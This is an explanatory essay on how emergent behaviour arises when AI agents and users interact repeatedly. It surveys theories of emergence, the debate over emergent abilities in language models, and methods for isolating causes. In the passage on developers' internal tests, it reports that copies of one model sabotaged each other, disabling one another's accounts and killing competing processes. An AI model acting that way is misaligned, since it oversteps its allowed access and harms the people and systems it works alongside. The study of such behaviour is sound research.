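# Emergent behaviour and capabilities from repeated interaction among AI systems and their users

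## What can change when AI systems interact repeatedly

Repeated interaction among artificial intelligence (AI) systems and their users is a series of exchanges in which earlier exchanges can affect later ones. Examples include a person returning to the same chatbot every morning and two trading programs responding to each other's prices a thousand times a day. Researchers routinely test AI models one at a time, but Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) note in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* that the consequences of many models acting together have been studied much less. The question is whether repeated interaction can produce behaviour, structure or capability that no designer specified. Behaviour is what a system does. Structure is a lasting pattern across several systems, such as a shared convention or a division of labour. A capability is a kind of task that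 a system or group of systems can do reliably.

By default, a language model's parameters are the same after a long conversation as they were before it. The effects of an exchange last only if some particular mechanism carries them over.

### Weights, context and agents

A language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, takes a stretch of text and computes a probability for each token (a word or a piece of a word) that might come next. Software around the model draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the computation again, so a reply of a few hundred words takes several hundred rounds. The probabilities depend on two things. One is the model's weights, the numbers inside it that training sets and that normally stay fixed while the model is in use. The other is its context: all the text the model has before it at that moment, including the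 developer's instructions, the user's messages and the model's own earlier replies. In short form, the model computes

P(next token | context, weights).

If a model answers differently on Friday than it did on Monday, its weights or its context have changed, or random sampling produced a different answer. A chatbot seems to remember the start of a conversation only because the software sends the whole transcript back through the model with every new message.

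An agent is a large language model (LLM) run in a loop with tools, so that it acts over many steps instead of giving one reply. Anthropic, which makes Claude, defines agents in nearly the same way, as "LLMs autonomously using tools in a loop". *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), describes the loop as planning, acting and observing. It names two kinds of software that sustain the loop: a harness, which turns the model's text into actions and the results back into text, and a scaffold, which supplies the tools, files and services. For example, if a user gives an agent a faulty program, the model writes a plan and a command that runs the program's tests. The harness runs the command and adds the error message to the context, the model writes a correction, and the cycle continues until the tests pass. *The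 2025 AI Agent Index*, a survey of 30 products (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), counts a product as an agent only if it can make at least three tool calls on its own and can write to a computer as well as converse.

One model can run as many agents at once, each with its own context. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes how similarly such agents can behave. In an early version of a game-building experiment, 30 agents on the same model came online together, and 18 of them created a code branch with the same name, "mvp-game-loop". In a writing exercise with no guidance on subject matter, several agents in several runs titled their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission". Anthropic's explanation is that agents differ only in context, scaffold and model, so they tend to act alike when all three match. Agreement among agents is therefore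 weak evidence that they influenced one another.

### Four places where effects persist

A user might repeatedly reward an assistant's short answers with thanks and a thumbs-up, and complain when an answer is longer than a paragraph.

Her preference for short answers first affects the model through the current context. By the tenth exchange, the transcript contains long answers followed by complaints and short answers followed by thanks, so the most likely continuation is another short answer. The model's weights haven't changed, so the long answers return when she opens a new conversation without that transcript. The effect may fade even sooner because models, as Reid and colleagues point out, tend to lose track of a task as the context lengthens.

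A stored memory gets round this. The software saves a note, perhaps "prefers brief replies", and inserts it into the context when the next conversation begins. AI Village, a long-running project of the non-profit AI Digest in which agents built on different companies' models work side by side, uses the same method. According to Shaastra's *How AI agents' societies evolve* (2026), each agent there summarises every session and adds the summary to a running text document. Adam Binksmith, a co-founder of AI Digest, told the magazine that different agents tend to track different aspects of their day. Such a memory is selective, and whatever the summary omits has no later effect, so two agents with identical weights could come to behave differently merely because their notes differ. Only experiments can show how much skill such notes can carry from task to task.

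The user's preference can also end up in a shared environment, which is anything outside the assistant that other people or systems use, such as files, web pages or a market. Suppose the assistant writes short help pages for her team. A colleague's assistant later reads them as samples of house style and writes short pages too, even though the two assistants have never exchanged a message and the colleague never asked for brevity. Wiping the first assistant's memory would now achieve little, because the pages would still be there.

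Reid and colleagues found this indirect kind of contact in the organisations they consulted, where agents working for different employees may encounter each other through documents, calendars and codebases. Agents that share a resource can overload it. Willis and colleagues imagine many assistants using one online service with limited capacity. Each does best for its own user by making heavy demands, but if too many do so, the service slows down for everybody. They also cite a real case in which programs gathering training data for language models sent so much traffic to small code-hosting websites that some went down. Anthropic produced a similar result deliberately by giving agents a job queue with finite bandwidth and no other means of coordinating. In one run, the agents submitted 2.4 million job requests, of which the system accepted 117. Agents also interact indirectly through markets,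 where a price that one agent posts becomes part of the next agent's input. In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) expect an economic layer to form in which agents transact too fast for direct human oversight.

Context, memory and environment all work on the model's circumstances. They alter the text that reaches it and leave the weights alone. Later training on records of use is the one route that changes the model itself. If the developer collects the user's thumbs-up clicks, pools them with those of many other people and adjusts the weights to make well-rated answers likelier, the next version may be brief with everyone, including people who prefer detail and never pressed a button. Her own clicks would hardly register in such a pool; the effect needs many users who lean the same way. It also arrives late, with a new version of the model, by which time nobody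 may connect it with the conversations that caused it. (Retraining on user feedback has a literature of its own, because the new version then shapes the next round of clicks.)

In principle, removing the possible sources of a change one at a time shows which one it depends on. If the short answers vanish in a new conversation, they depended on the context. If they survive there but vanish when the user deletes the saved notes, they depended on memory. Testing a copy of the assistant with empty notes and no access to the team's files shows whether the environment was responsible. If the answers are still short, comparing the model with its earlier version shows whether training caused the change. In practice, these sources can overlap. For example, a help page on the public web is part of the shared environment and may later become training data.

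### Users on one side, other systems on the other

Exchanges between a user and a system differ from exchanges between two systems, and the differences affect what one can infer from them. Users bring their own memory and purposes, and may change as much as the assistant does. For example, someone who gets short answers may start to ask narrower questions. Users also set the pace, but they can still have a great deal of contact with a system. In a study of about 400,000 sessions with its coding agent Claude Code, Anthropic reported average use of 20 hours a week.

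When two AI systems interact, neither has to tire or log off, and both may run on the same weights. How much they actually exchange varies a lot. Reid and colleagues describe customer-service products in which one agent routes a query to a specialist agent and passes on the entire original context. Often only one agent is active at a time, and the researchers see minimal scope for anything to emerge between the agents. According to Anthropic, agents already work together efficiently when one can treat another as a tool with a defined input and output, but they struggle when they must deal with each other as long-lived peers with separate goals. Part of the reason is that people cooperate with help from reputations and from colleagues who remember them, and Anthropic observes that agents so far have neither. Without memory or a shared record, agents cannot draw on their previous interactions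 with each other.

### Three settings for the evidence

The evidence comes from laboratory simulations, developers' internal training and testing, and public deployment. A finding from one of these settings may not hold in the others.

Researchers can rerun a simulation with one thing changed, which gives them more control than any real deployment offers. Willis and colleagues had language models write strategies for simple games of cooperation, turned the strategies into code, and played them against each other in groups of up to 256, with 200 repetitions for every mixture of selfish and collective strategies. This control requires simplification. Their players are anonymous, cannot communicate and follow fixed programs, though the programs do respond to the history of play. Willis and colleagues call their analysis of imitation among users "structural rather than predictive", because it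 identifies the states a population would tend towards but not when any actual population would reach them.

Richer simulations tend not to be repeated. The company Emergence AI populated four identical virtual worlds with agents from a single model each, and a fifth with a mixture of models. Claude agents stayed honest among themselves but behaved differently in the mixed world, which the company's researchers attributed to the influence of the other agents. They may well be right, but Shaastra describes one world for each condition, and a single run makes it hard to distinguish the other agents' influence from chance.

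Developers testing their own systems can keep complete records, use models they have not released, and repeat a test many times. Anthropic asked three copies of one model to rewrite the same piece of software, each in a different programming language, without telling any of them about the others. The copies soon treated each other as deliberate saboteurs, disabling one another's accounts and writing scripts that killed competing processes. Across 120 runs per model, 98 per cent of those with Mythos 5 ended in a truce, while most with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled. Such a comparison is only possible with repeated runs. However, all the agents were Claude models, on a task that Anthropic had designed to create conflict, and the company expects agents outside such tests to vary more, because they will have different backgrounds and will presumably not all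 be Claudes. Internal training needs separate treatment because the weights change while the agents interact, so a new behaviour may come from the interaction, the training, or both.

Only public deployment, meaning the use of a system by the public or by an organisation, can establish that something happens under real conditions. Causes are harder to establish there, because there is seldom a comparison group and outsiders rarely know what instructions an agent had. Staufer and colleagues found no public information for 135 of the 240 safety-related entries in their index. Most of the 30 products do not by default disclose to third parties that they are AI, so an observer may be unable to tell a conversation between two agents from one between an agent and a person. Tests of the model alone cannot make up for this missing information, because an agent's risks depend on its tools and its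 degree of autonomy, according to the AI Agent Index website. Deployment and testing can still inform each other. Anthropic modelled its test of three rival agents on behaviour it had observed in real deployment, and the test allowed the company to vary the model and count the outcomes.

AI Village doesn't fit neatly into any of the three. Its agents have email and act on the real internet, but the organisers set most of their goals. *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* (Kozobarich, 2026) follows the project as it grew from four agents to 27 and calls it "closer to a field site" than a controlled experiment. The project is useful for identifying behaviours to look for, but it provides poor evidence of how often they happen.

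### How much interaction there is in late 2026

OpenAI's products have 1.2 billion weekly users, according to its *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026). Agents account for a small but fast-growing part of this use. In June 2026, OpenAI's *Codex is becoming a productivity tool for everyone* (2026) reported more than 5 million weekly users of Codex, its agent for coding and office work. By the end of September, Codex and ChatGPT Work together had over 35 million, according to the Chinese news site Sina in *OpenAI宣布ChatGPT周活跃用户超12亿，AI加速走向工作场景* (2026). The later figure includes an additional product, so the two can't be used to calculate a growth rate. In a survey by the consultancy McKinsey, reported in *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, 2026), the share of respondents from large organisations that were scaling up agents rose from 27 to 40 per cent in a year, while the share for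 smaller organisations stayed at 22 per cent.

None of these figures measures interaction between agents. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues found in *The Shift to Agentic AI* that more than 10 per cent of Codex users manage three or more agents at the same time at some point each week, but agents working on separate tasks do not interact. Reid and colleagues, describing the situation in mid-2026, concluded that multi-agent coordination by design "is rare", because organisations have several agents but do not build systems that connect them. The main exception they found was in coding, where one agent starts others and gives them parts of a task. Unplanned contact is probably more common than planned contact, and the opportunities for it are growing. By Anthropic's count, the share of projects on the code-sharing site GitHub that show coding-agent activity has more than doubled since late 2025.

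Agents that belong to different people and organisations mostly do not yet interact regularly. In *Who governs the swarm?*, written at the end of November 2026, the complexity scientist Baronchelli (2026) described such interactions as "what comes next". He contrasted them with a swarm of agents, all under a single owner, that had organised itself that summer inside an evaluation environment. For now, much of the evidence on interactions between agents therefore comes from simulations and developers' own tests.

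## What it means to call a behaviour emergent

Researchers tend to call a behaviour emergent when a group of agents does something that nobody told it to do. The word has several meanings, and a behaviour can be emergent in one sense but not in another. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, G. H. Lewes coined the term in 1875 for effects that cannot be calculated by adding or subtracting their causes. He contrasted these with resultant effects, which can. The weight of a full suitcase, for example, is resultant because it is the weight of the case plus that of its contents.

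Later definitions differ on what replaces the sum. Three examples show the differences: patterns in the Game of Life, a simple computer world; a language model that can add three-digit numbers when smaller models of the same design can't; and the truces that copies of Anthropic's Mythos 5 reached, in almost every test run, after sabotaging each other's work.

### Anderson's "More Is Different"

Much of the current usage goes back to "More Is Different", a 1972 essay by the physicist Philip Anderson. Anderson accepted that all matter obeys one set of fundamental laws, but denied that anyone could therefore reconstruct the rest of science from them. His simplest example was ammonia, a pyramid of one nitrogen atom and three hydrogen atoms that turns itself inside out some 30 billion times a second. A similar molecule twice as heavy does so at a tenth of the rate. A sugar molecule, with about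 40 atoms, never does, so it can keep a left-handed or right-handed form. The same laws apply to all three, but handedness becomes a lasting property only in the larger molecules. Knowing the laws may not help much in finding such properties. Physicists had all the laws they needed to explain superconductivity 30 years before they explained it.

Anderson's idea suits large language models fairly well, since they have much the same components as small ones, only more of them. It suits the truces badly, because only three agents took part in each run and what mattered was that they got in each other's way. The essay also leaves open how to tell a difference in kind from a large difference in degree, a question that later became the main dispute about language models.

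### Weak emergence

*Weak Emergence* (Bedau, 1997) gives a more exact definition. It applies to a system made of small parts that change from one moment to the next according to a rule. A large-scale fact about the system is weakly emergent if it can be derived from that rule, the starting conditions and any later outside influence, but only by simulating the system step by step.

Bedau's main illustration is John Conway's Game of Life, which is played on a grid of cells, each alive or dead. Every cell has eight neighbours. At each step, a dead cell comes alive if exactly three of its neighbours are alive, and a live cell survives only if two or three are. One arrangement of five live cells, the glider, returns to its original shape every four steps, one cell further along the diagonal. It seems to crawl across the grid, although the rule contains nothing about shapes or movement.

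However, a lone glider is a poor example of weak emergence, because working through four steps is enough to predict that it will be a million cells away after four million. In Bedau's cases, no such shortcut is known. One example is whether a random starting pattern will ever produce a glider. In one of his random starts, a glider was forming by step 26, while in another none had appeared by step 115. The R pentomino, which has five live cells like the glider, produces debris and gliders until it settles down after 1,103 steps, and as far as anyone knows, the only way to find that out is to run it.

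Even a calculator of unlimited speed would have to go through the steps, so weak emergence, for Bedau, does not depend on human ignorance. There is seldom a proof that no shortcut exists, and he relies on experience instead. *Setting the Demons Loose*, a reply to computational accounts of this sort, argues that the lack of a shortcut guarantees neither unpredictability nor emergence. The definition is also very broad. Bedau concedes that a knife's ability to slice bread may count as weakly emergent from its molecules, and that many weakly emergent facts are of no interest. Berenstain, in *Strengthening Weak Emergence*, would narrow the definition by requiring that the large-scale states also be compressible. A glider in the Game of Life has a description much shorter than a list of cells, whereas scattered debris may have no such description.

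The definition of weak emergence covers nearly everything a language model does. Nobody knows how to obtain a model's 300-word reply except by computing it token by token. Random sampling doesn't change this, because Bedau treats each chance outcome as another outside condition. The truces and three-digit addition are therefore weakly emergent, but so is an ordinary reply from one model running alone. Weak emergence explains why researchers have to run groups of agents to learn what they will do, but it can't show what the interaction contributed.

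### Strong emergence

Chalmers (2002), in *Varieties of Emergence*, calls a phenomenon strongly emergent when truths about it cannot be deduced, even in principle, from truths about the lower level. His definition of weak emergence is looser than Bedau's, because it requires only that the phenomenon be unexpected given the lower-level principles. Gliders are weakly emergent in this sense, since few people would guess them from the rule, but they are not strongly emergent, because they can be deduced from the rule and the starting pattern. Chalmers thinks consciousness is the only clear case of strong emergence. He argues that a colour-blind scientist with complete physical knowledge of the brain still could not deduce what it is like to see red.

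Few people apply the notion of strong emergence to software. The weights, code, context and random numbers drawn during a run together fix every token, so an engineer with a complete record could in principle reproduce the run. The physicist Paul Davies, quoted on the website Closer to Truth, argues more generally that strong emergence can't occur in a system that is causally closed at the microscopic level, because the lower-level rules leave "no room for additional principles to operate". Bedau complains that strong emergence is "uncomfortably like magic" and has produced no thriving line of research.

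Murialdo, Cespedes and Cifuentes dissent in *A deductive argument for strong emergence based on the Halting Problem*, which starts from the proof that no general procedure can tell, for every program, whether it will ever stop. Bedau notes that the same limit holds in the Game of Life, because one can build a universal computer out of gliders. But he draws the opposite conclusion, since each particular history still follows from the rule step by step. That seems right for the truces too, because every message in them follows from the models and what the models received. A human user complicates matters because nobody has a complete record of a person, but that is a practical limit rather than one in principle.

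### Four properties that the word runs together

People who call a behaviour emergent may mean that nobody specified it, that nobody intended it, that nobody foresaw it, or that it cannot be reduced to its parts. A behaviour can meet any one of these descriptions without meeting the others.

A simple spam filter learns a score for every word from labelled messages, then adds up the scores of the words in each new message. Nobody wrote a rule that "lottery" should count against a message, so that behaviour is unspecified. But the developers wanted the filter to learn such things and expected it to pick out that word, and its classification of a message depends only on a sum. Suppose one of them then adds a rule that blocks every message containing "lottery", knowing that it will block a few innocent ones. Blocking those messages is unintended, but she specified and foresaw it, and the filter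 does it without anything else being involved.

A result can be unforeseen without seeming emergent. Chalmers gives programs in COBOL, an old business language, as examples of software whose results hardly feel emergent. A COBOL payroll program prints a wage bill that nobody knew in advance, but its programmer wrote it to add up the wages and wanted that total. An XOR gate is a circuit that outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. Engineers can build it from simpler gates, none of which does this alone. Its behaviour is therefore irreducible to the parts in the modest sense that it depends on how they connect, but engineers specify, intend and foresee all of it. Chalmers remarks that if this kind of irreducibility were enough, filing cabinets and packs of cards would have plenty of emergent properties.

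Chalmers also discusses Douglas Hofstadter's example of an operating system that overloads at about 35 users. Nobody wrote that limit into the system or wanted it there, and no single user causes the overload. The first overload presumably surprised everyone, but by the third the operators expect it, although nothing in the machine has changed. Whether a behaviour is unforeseen therefore depends on who is watching and when, and Chalmers accepts that emergence, as he uses the word here, is partly psychological. He ultimately favours defining emergence relative to design, as the appearance of interesting properties that were not among the designer's goals.

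However, goals are hard to check from outside, and whether anyone foresaw a behaviour is a poor guide to whether it deserves study. The sabotage in Anthropic's test must have been at least partly foreseen, because the test copied conduct from real deployment, but it is still worth studying. Researchers can more easily establish whether anyone specified a behaviour and whether it depends on the parts being together.

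### Abilities that appear as models grow

In machine learning, the word acquired another meaning. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, called an ability emergent if it is absent from smaller models but present in larger ones, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. They took their general idea of emergence from Anderson. One of their examples was three-digit addition. A model with 6 billion parameters got 1 per cent of such sums right, one with 13 billion got 8 per cent, and one with 175 billion got 80 per cent (results cited in Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025, *Large Language Models and Emergence*). On a test of word meaning, OpenAI's GPT-3 did no better than chance even at its largest size, and its developers suspected that its architecture or training objective was the cause. Google's PaLM later passed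 the test at 540 billion parameters without the changes they had suggested.

In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, replied that the researcher's choice of metric can create such a jump. Suppose an answer is ten tokens long and earns a mark only if every token is right. If the model gets each token right with probability p, and the tokens are independent, then

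P(whole answer right) = p¹⁰.

At p = 0.80 this is about 0.11, and at p = 0.95 it is about 0.60, so a steady improvement per token raises the score more than fivefold. The average number of wrong tokens, 10 × (1 − p), falls linearly over the same range.

| Accuracy per token | Chance that all ten are right | Average number of wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.001 | 5.0 |
| 0.80 | 0.11 | 2.0 |
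| 0.90 | 0.35 | 1.0 |
| 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.5 |
| 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.1 |

A small test can make gradual improvement look even more like a sudden jump. If a model has a 0.50 chance of getting each token right, and the tokens are independent, it will answer about one in a thousand ten-token questions correctly. On a test of a hundred such questions, it will most likely score zero and appear to lack the ability. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that tokens are not independent, but their data followed the same pattern. When they scored GPT-3 models' arithmetic by the number of wrong digits, performance improved smoothly with size, and with more test questions even the smallest model beat chance. On BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, more than 92 per cent of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two all-or-nothing metrics. They also produced apparent jumps in image-processing networks,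 where nobody had reported any, by choosing a sharp enough metric.

Wei and colleagues had already found that small models' probabilities for the correct answers improved while their scores stayed flat, but this did not enable them to predict when the scores would rise sharply. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025), a review of the debate, treats the choice of metric as partly a question of what counts as mastering a task. Someone who needs a bank balance has no use for one with nine of its ten digits correct, so a model's usefulness may jump even when the underlying improvement is gradual.

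Later experiments found jumps that persist when the metric changes. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Du and colleagues tested models on two large sets of exam questions at different points in training. Accuracy and two continuous measures began to improve only once the model's pre-training loss, its average error in predicting text, had fallen below a threshold. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025), Zhao, Qin and colleagues attributed many breakthroughs to random variation between training runs. If one in ten runs of a small model and six in ten runs of a larger model learn a task, and the other runs learn almost nothing, a laboratory that trains each size once will probably see the small model fail and the larger one succeed. It would then report a jump, although the larger size only made learning the task more likely.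 These results also held under continuous measures.

Work from 2026 has begun to identify what changes inside the model. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) reports that patching a few attention heads, the components that relate one token to others, can bring out a capability before it would have arisen naturally. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe models that, within a short period of training, became markedly better at using earlier parts of their context, just as a particular kind of attention head formed. They also report a method that fine-tunes small models to predict whether an ability will appear in models trained with up to four times as much computing power. So the metric explains many of the reported jumps but not all, and some of the real ones can be predicted. *From Approximation to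 Emergence* (2026) recommends four checks before claiming emergence: trying a continuous score, separating easy questions from hard ones, varying the prompts and looking for internal changes that precede the jump.

All of this concerns single models tested alone. Three-digit addition, which is emergent in Wei's sense or was at least a leading candidate, involves no interaction. But the same arithmetic applies to groups. If a truce requires all ten agents to accept, raising each agent's probability of accepting from 0.80 to 0.95 likewise raises the chance of a truce from 0.11 to 0.60, even though no agent has influenced another.

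### The stricter standard of Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell

Krakauer and colleagues call a behaviour emergent only if there is a new, shorter description of the system that still predicts what it will do. For example, engineers can predict the flow of water from a few bulk quantities, such as pressure and total mass, without following any molecule. These coarse-grained variables "screen off" the molecular detail, meaning that adding it would not improve the prediction. They think sudden jumps and observers' surprise have little to do with emergence. A program that works only once its last loop is in place also improves suddenly, but that does not make the improvement emergent.

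In a language model, such variables would have to exist inside the network and produce its behaviour. The researchers list five conditions, at least some of which should hold: adding more components produces a new internal organisation; the system goes through something like a phase transition; it forms compressed representations and uses them; it finds a new internal "alphabet" for encoding regularities; and it can use what it learns on one task for others. Their best-known candidate is OthelloGPT, a small model that was trained only on sequences of legal moves in the board game Othello and formed an internal representation of the board. They are unsure even about this case, because a later study described the representation as a "bag of heuristics" and the evidence that the model relied on it was weak.

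To call a behaviour emergent, Krakauer and colleagues want to see the local mechanism as well as the global property, partly because language models are engineered. Nobody designed the electrical properties of quartz, which come from many simple atoms following simple rules. They call this "knowledge-out" emergence. Brains, economies and language models are "knowledge-in" systems, which take their complexity from a complex environment. Training adjusts every weight in a language model separately on an enormous amount of text, so an ability that looks new may simply have been in the text. They therefore don't accept outward performance alone as evidence of emergence.

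The lone glider does well on this standard, because "one cell diagonally every four steps" predicts its path without reference to single cells. It failed Bedau's test for the same reason, since that description is a shortcut for predicting the path. The evidence that Krakauer and colleagues reviewed for three-digit addition was incomplete. The truces would qualify if some feature of the group, such as the number of accounts disabled so far, predicted when peace would come, regardless of what each agent had in its context. The mechanism may be easier to find in a group than in a neural network, because agents leave messages and files that researchers can read. Krakauer and colleagues accept stigmergy as an example of emergence, in which insects coordinate through chemical traces they leave in their surroundings. Agents may coordinate through shared files in much the same way.

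### Capability, behaviour and a working definition

Emergent behaviour and emergent capability need different evidence. A single run can show that three agents sabotaged one another. To show that a group has gained a capability, researchers need repeated success on new versions of a task and some assurance that the agents are not reciting training data or exploiting a shortcut. Emergent behaviour can even reduce what a group is able to do, as happened when Anthropic's agents flooded their job queue. Krakauer and colleagues also distinguish capability from intelligence, which they define as solving many problems with a few reusable ideas, so on their view a calculator has capability but not intelligence.

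From here on, a behaviour, structure or capability is interaction-emergent if no designer specified it and it appears when systems interact, but not when the same systems run alone or when their outputs are merely pooled. The systems may be several AI systems, or an AI system and its user. Designers specify a behaviour by writing it into code or instructions, or by deliberately training for it; if training didn't count, everything a spam filter learns would count as unspecified. How to tell where a behaviour came from is a separate problem. The behaviour need not be surprising, appear suddenly or be impossible to deduce. In *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, Riedl and Rosas (2026) would add a formal criterion, synergy, which is information about an outcome that the parts carry only jointly.

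Three-digit addition fails this definition, because one model can do it alone. The code-branch name that Anthropic's near-identical agents had in common most likely fails it too. The truces are harder to judge, because an agent running alone has nobody to make peace with, so the absence of a truce there proves very little. A better comparison would show each agent the same recorded acts of sabotage, with no live opponent. If every copy of Mythos 5 still offered peace, the truces would be largely the sum of what each copy was already disposed to do. There is some reason to suspect this, because Anthropic's older models mostly reached no truce on the same task.

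## Designed, trained or produced by interaction

Suppose five copies of one model answer a company's customer emails and can pass cases to each other. After a month, the third copy handles nearly all the refunds, although nobody remembers giving it that job. This division of labour could have come about in four ways.

Copies of a model that share casework may come to divide it so that one copy handles the refunds. A designer may have specified this division, perhaps through a rule in the software that sends each case to whichever agent last closed a similar one. The model's developer may have deliberately trained for it by rewarding teams whose members specialised. It may be a side effect of training the model to predict human writing, because people in offices tend to give work to whoever has done it before and the copies do the same. Or it may have come from the interaction. In that case,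 one copy happened to get the first refund, the others saw this in the case records and sent it the second, and each refund it closed made it a more obvious choice for the next.

Developers can usually check whether they specified a behaviour or trained for it, because code, instructions and reward rules leave records. Side effects of training and patterns that arise between finished systems leave no such record. Both can surprise the people who built the model, and both may go unnoticed until agents meet, because an agent working alone has no other agent to pass a case to. The refund example probably involves both. The habit of deferring to experience would come from training, while the lasting arrangement, and the accident that it fell to the third copy, would come from interaction among the five copies.

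Ferrarotti, Campedelli and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI collective behavior needs an interactionist paradigm*, regard this mixture as the distinctive feature of groups of language models. The agents start with extensive knowledge and "implicit social priors" from training, then adapt to what they read in context. In older computer simulations of societies, the agents followed a few simple rules and were not trained on text, so a pattern had fewer possible sources. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) warns that experimental materials can leak into training data, so that a model performs from memory. A group of agents that reproduces a famous result from social psychology might therefore be recalling it from training.

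### Removing possible causes one at a time

*Exploring Causal Mechanisms with Generative Agent-Based Models* (2026) points out that researchers can't tell which rule produced a collective pattern just by looking at the pattern. They have to intervene, as in the earlier example of the assistant and its short answers. For the refund specialist, the steps and some possible results would be as follows.

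| Step | Possible result | What it would show |
|---|---|---|
| Hold the weights fixed | The specialist appears only if the developer retrains the model between weeks | Training on the case records produced it |
| Run each agent alone on the same emails | The third copy already picks out refunds and leaves other cases | Its own instructions or dispositions are enough |
| Let the agents interact, in many separate runs | The third copy specialises every time | Something sets it apart, such as its place in a list |
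| | A different copy specialises each time | Shared dispositions favour specialising, and the history of the run picks the specialist |
| Move the specialist to another team | It goes on collecting refunds | It carries the pattern with it, probably in its notes |
| | It stops | The pattern depended on its old partners or their records |
| Erase every agent's memory | The pattern stays | Shared records or instructions maintain it |
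| | The pattern vanishes, and later a new specialist emerges | Memory maintained it, and interaction can rebuild it |
| Remove suggestive instructions | The pattern vanishes | The designer had more or less asked for it |

Running the agents alone raises the same problem as it did for the truces, and recorded messages are again a better control. An agent would receive messages that its colleagues wrote in a different run, which look like normal office traffic but don't respond to anything it does. If it still hands over its refunds, the messages alone are enough to trigger the habit. If it does so only with live colleagues, their adjustment to each other matters. Replaying the agent's own transcript up to the final step would not work as a control, because the same weights and context always give the same probabilities.

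Experimenters can also shuffle partners message by message. Each agent receives the usual number of messages, but from randomly chosen agents, so it has as much to read as before but no stable relationship with any other agent. If an agent stays specialised under these conditions, its specialisation doesn't depend on particular partners.

Suggestive instructions can be subtle. Telling agents that they are "a team with complementary strengths" invites them to specialise, and so does naming one of them "billing-3". Researchers can delete such a suggestion to see whether the agents still specialise, but the change in wording could itself alter their behaviour. According to *Agentic Large Language Models*, models can be highly sensitive to seemingly irrelevant details of a prompt, such as word order and commas, and can give different answers from one run to the next. Researchers therefore need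 to test several wordings with the suggestion and several without it, preferably on more than one model.

The software around the agents should be tested in the same way. *The Contagion Tensor* (2026) describes a hypothetical simulator that combines a content generator, a network and a "sentiment amplifier", in which a researcher finds that negative posts spread faster than positive ones. The researcher should switch off each module in turn before calling this emergent. If the difference disappears when the amplifier is off, it was programmed rather than emergent. The paper also compares isolated agents with agents that exchange information, using an index of coupling between their outputs. The index is 1.0 for isolated agents by construction and rose only to 1.01 with exchange, which by the paper's standard would count as no detected effect of communication. The agents in this comparison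 had uniform personas, so the result is weak evidence about more varied groups.

Removing causes shows which ones a pattern needs, but not how much each contributed. If an agent stops specialising when researchers erase its memories, and also when they cut off its messages, then the specialisation depended on both, and no percentage of it can be assigned to either one.

People are another possible cause, and are easily overlooked. Someone may tell an agent what to post, write it a persona that all but dictates the result, or publish only the one striking run out of fifty. In a laboratory, researchers can keep people out during a run and log every instruction given beforehand. In public deployment, they have to rely on traces such as timing. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) classed 54.8 per cent of the agents with enough posts to judge on one social network as human-influenced, on the basis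 of timing. Human influence is misleading when researchers credit the agents with something a person dictated, but it does not always spoil the evidence. In a study of what develops between an assistant and its user, the user's replies are half of the interaction.

### The argument that everything is in the weights

A sceptic might say that this whole procedure is unnecessary, because nothing new can arise between language models in the first place. Set out in steps, the argument runs:

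1. A model's weights and context together fix the probability of each token it produces.
2. Everything an agent does consists of such tokens, which software turns into messages and commands.
3. The weights do not change while the agents interact.
4. A group of agents contains nothing except the agents and ordinary software.
5. Therefore, whatever the group does was already in the weights before the agents met.

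The four premises are true of most agents in use today. The conclusion doesn't follow from them, because the first premise names two things that fix the output and the conclusion keeps only one. The context does not exist before the interaction. After every exchange,

new context = old context + the agent's message + the partner's reply,

and the partner's reply depends on what the agent wrote. The weights settle how the model would respond to any given text, but the interaction settles which texts it gets.

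Suppose a model answers every thank-you with a thank-you. A developer who tests it alone sends one, gets one back and finds nothing wrong. But if two copies of the model are talking and one thanks the other, they will keep exchanging thanks until somebody stops them. The habit is in the model's weights, but the endless exchange arises only through interaction, so a test that ends after one reply can't reveal it. A thoughtful developer could have predicted this loop. It is much harder to predict what will happen when agents write long messages, edit files and remember some of what happened.

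Running more solo tests doesn't necessarily help. If a model does something harmful only in a situation that turns up in one of every million solo tests, a developer who runs 10,000 tests has about a 1 per cent chance of encountering it. Two interacting agents might steer each other into that situation every day. Ferrarotti and colleagues argue on similar grounds that researchers have to study groups as groups, because what a model has learned and its social context jointly shape how it behaves.

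The sceptic's weaker claim, that the behaviour was latent because some context would have brought it out, is true but almost uninformative. A language model gives every possible token some probability above zero, so next week's winning lottery numbers are latent in it too. If a user gives the model a password and it later repeats it, nobody would say that it had learned the password in training.

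Still, the argument is right that interaction cannot give a model with fixed weights a new way of responding to a given text, and a developer can stop the thank-you loop by retraining the model to leave a thank-you unanswered. *Conversable Complexity* (2026) goes too far in the other direction when it calls an isolated language model "an inert artefact" and locates the life-like properties in the interactions. The same interactions may have different results if the model is replaced by one with different habits.

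### Creating an ability or eliciting one

The same dispute arises over capabilities. Two agents may each fail a task alone but solve it together by exchanging clues. The exchange might have created a new ability, or it might have given the agents the information they needed to use an ability they already had.

*AsymPuzl* (Cadet, Koh and Chin, 2025) shows the difference with a puzzle for two agents. One agent, Alice, knows which shape belongs in each position but not the colours, while the other, Bob, knows the colour of each shape but not the positions. With five pieces, each agent starts with 5! = 120 possible arrangements, and only one remains once they have shared everything they know. Pairs of GPT-5 and pairs of Claude 4.0 solved all 30 puzzles, usually in two turns. Without feedback on their progress, pairs of GPT-4o solved 43 per cent. Pairs of GPT-3.5-turbo solved none and tended to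 ignore each other's messages.

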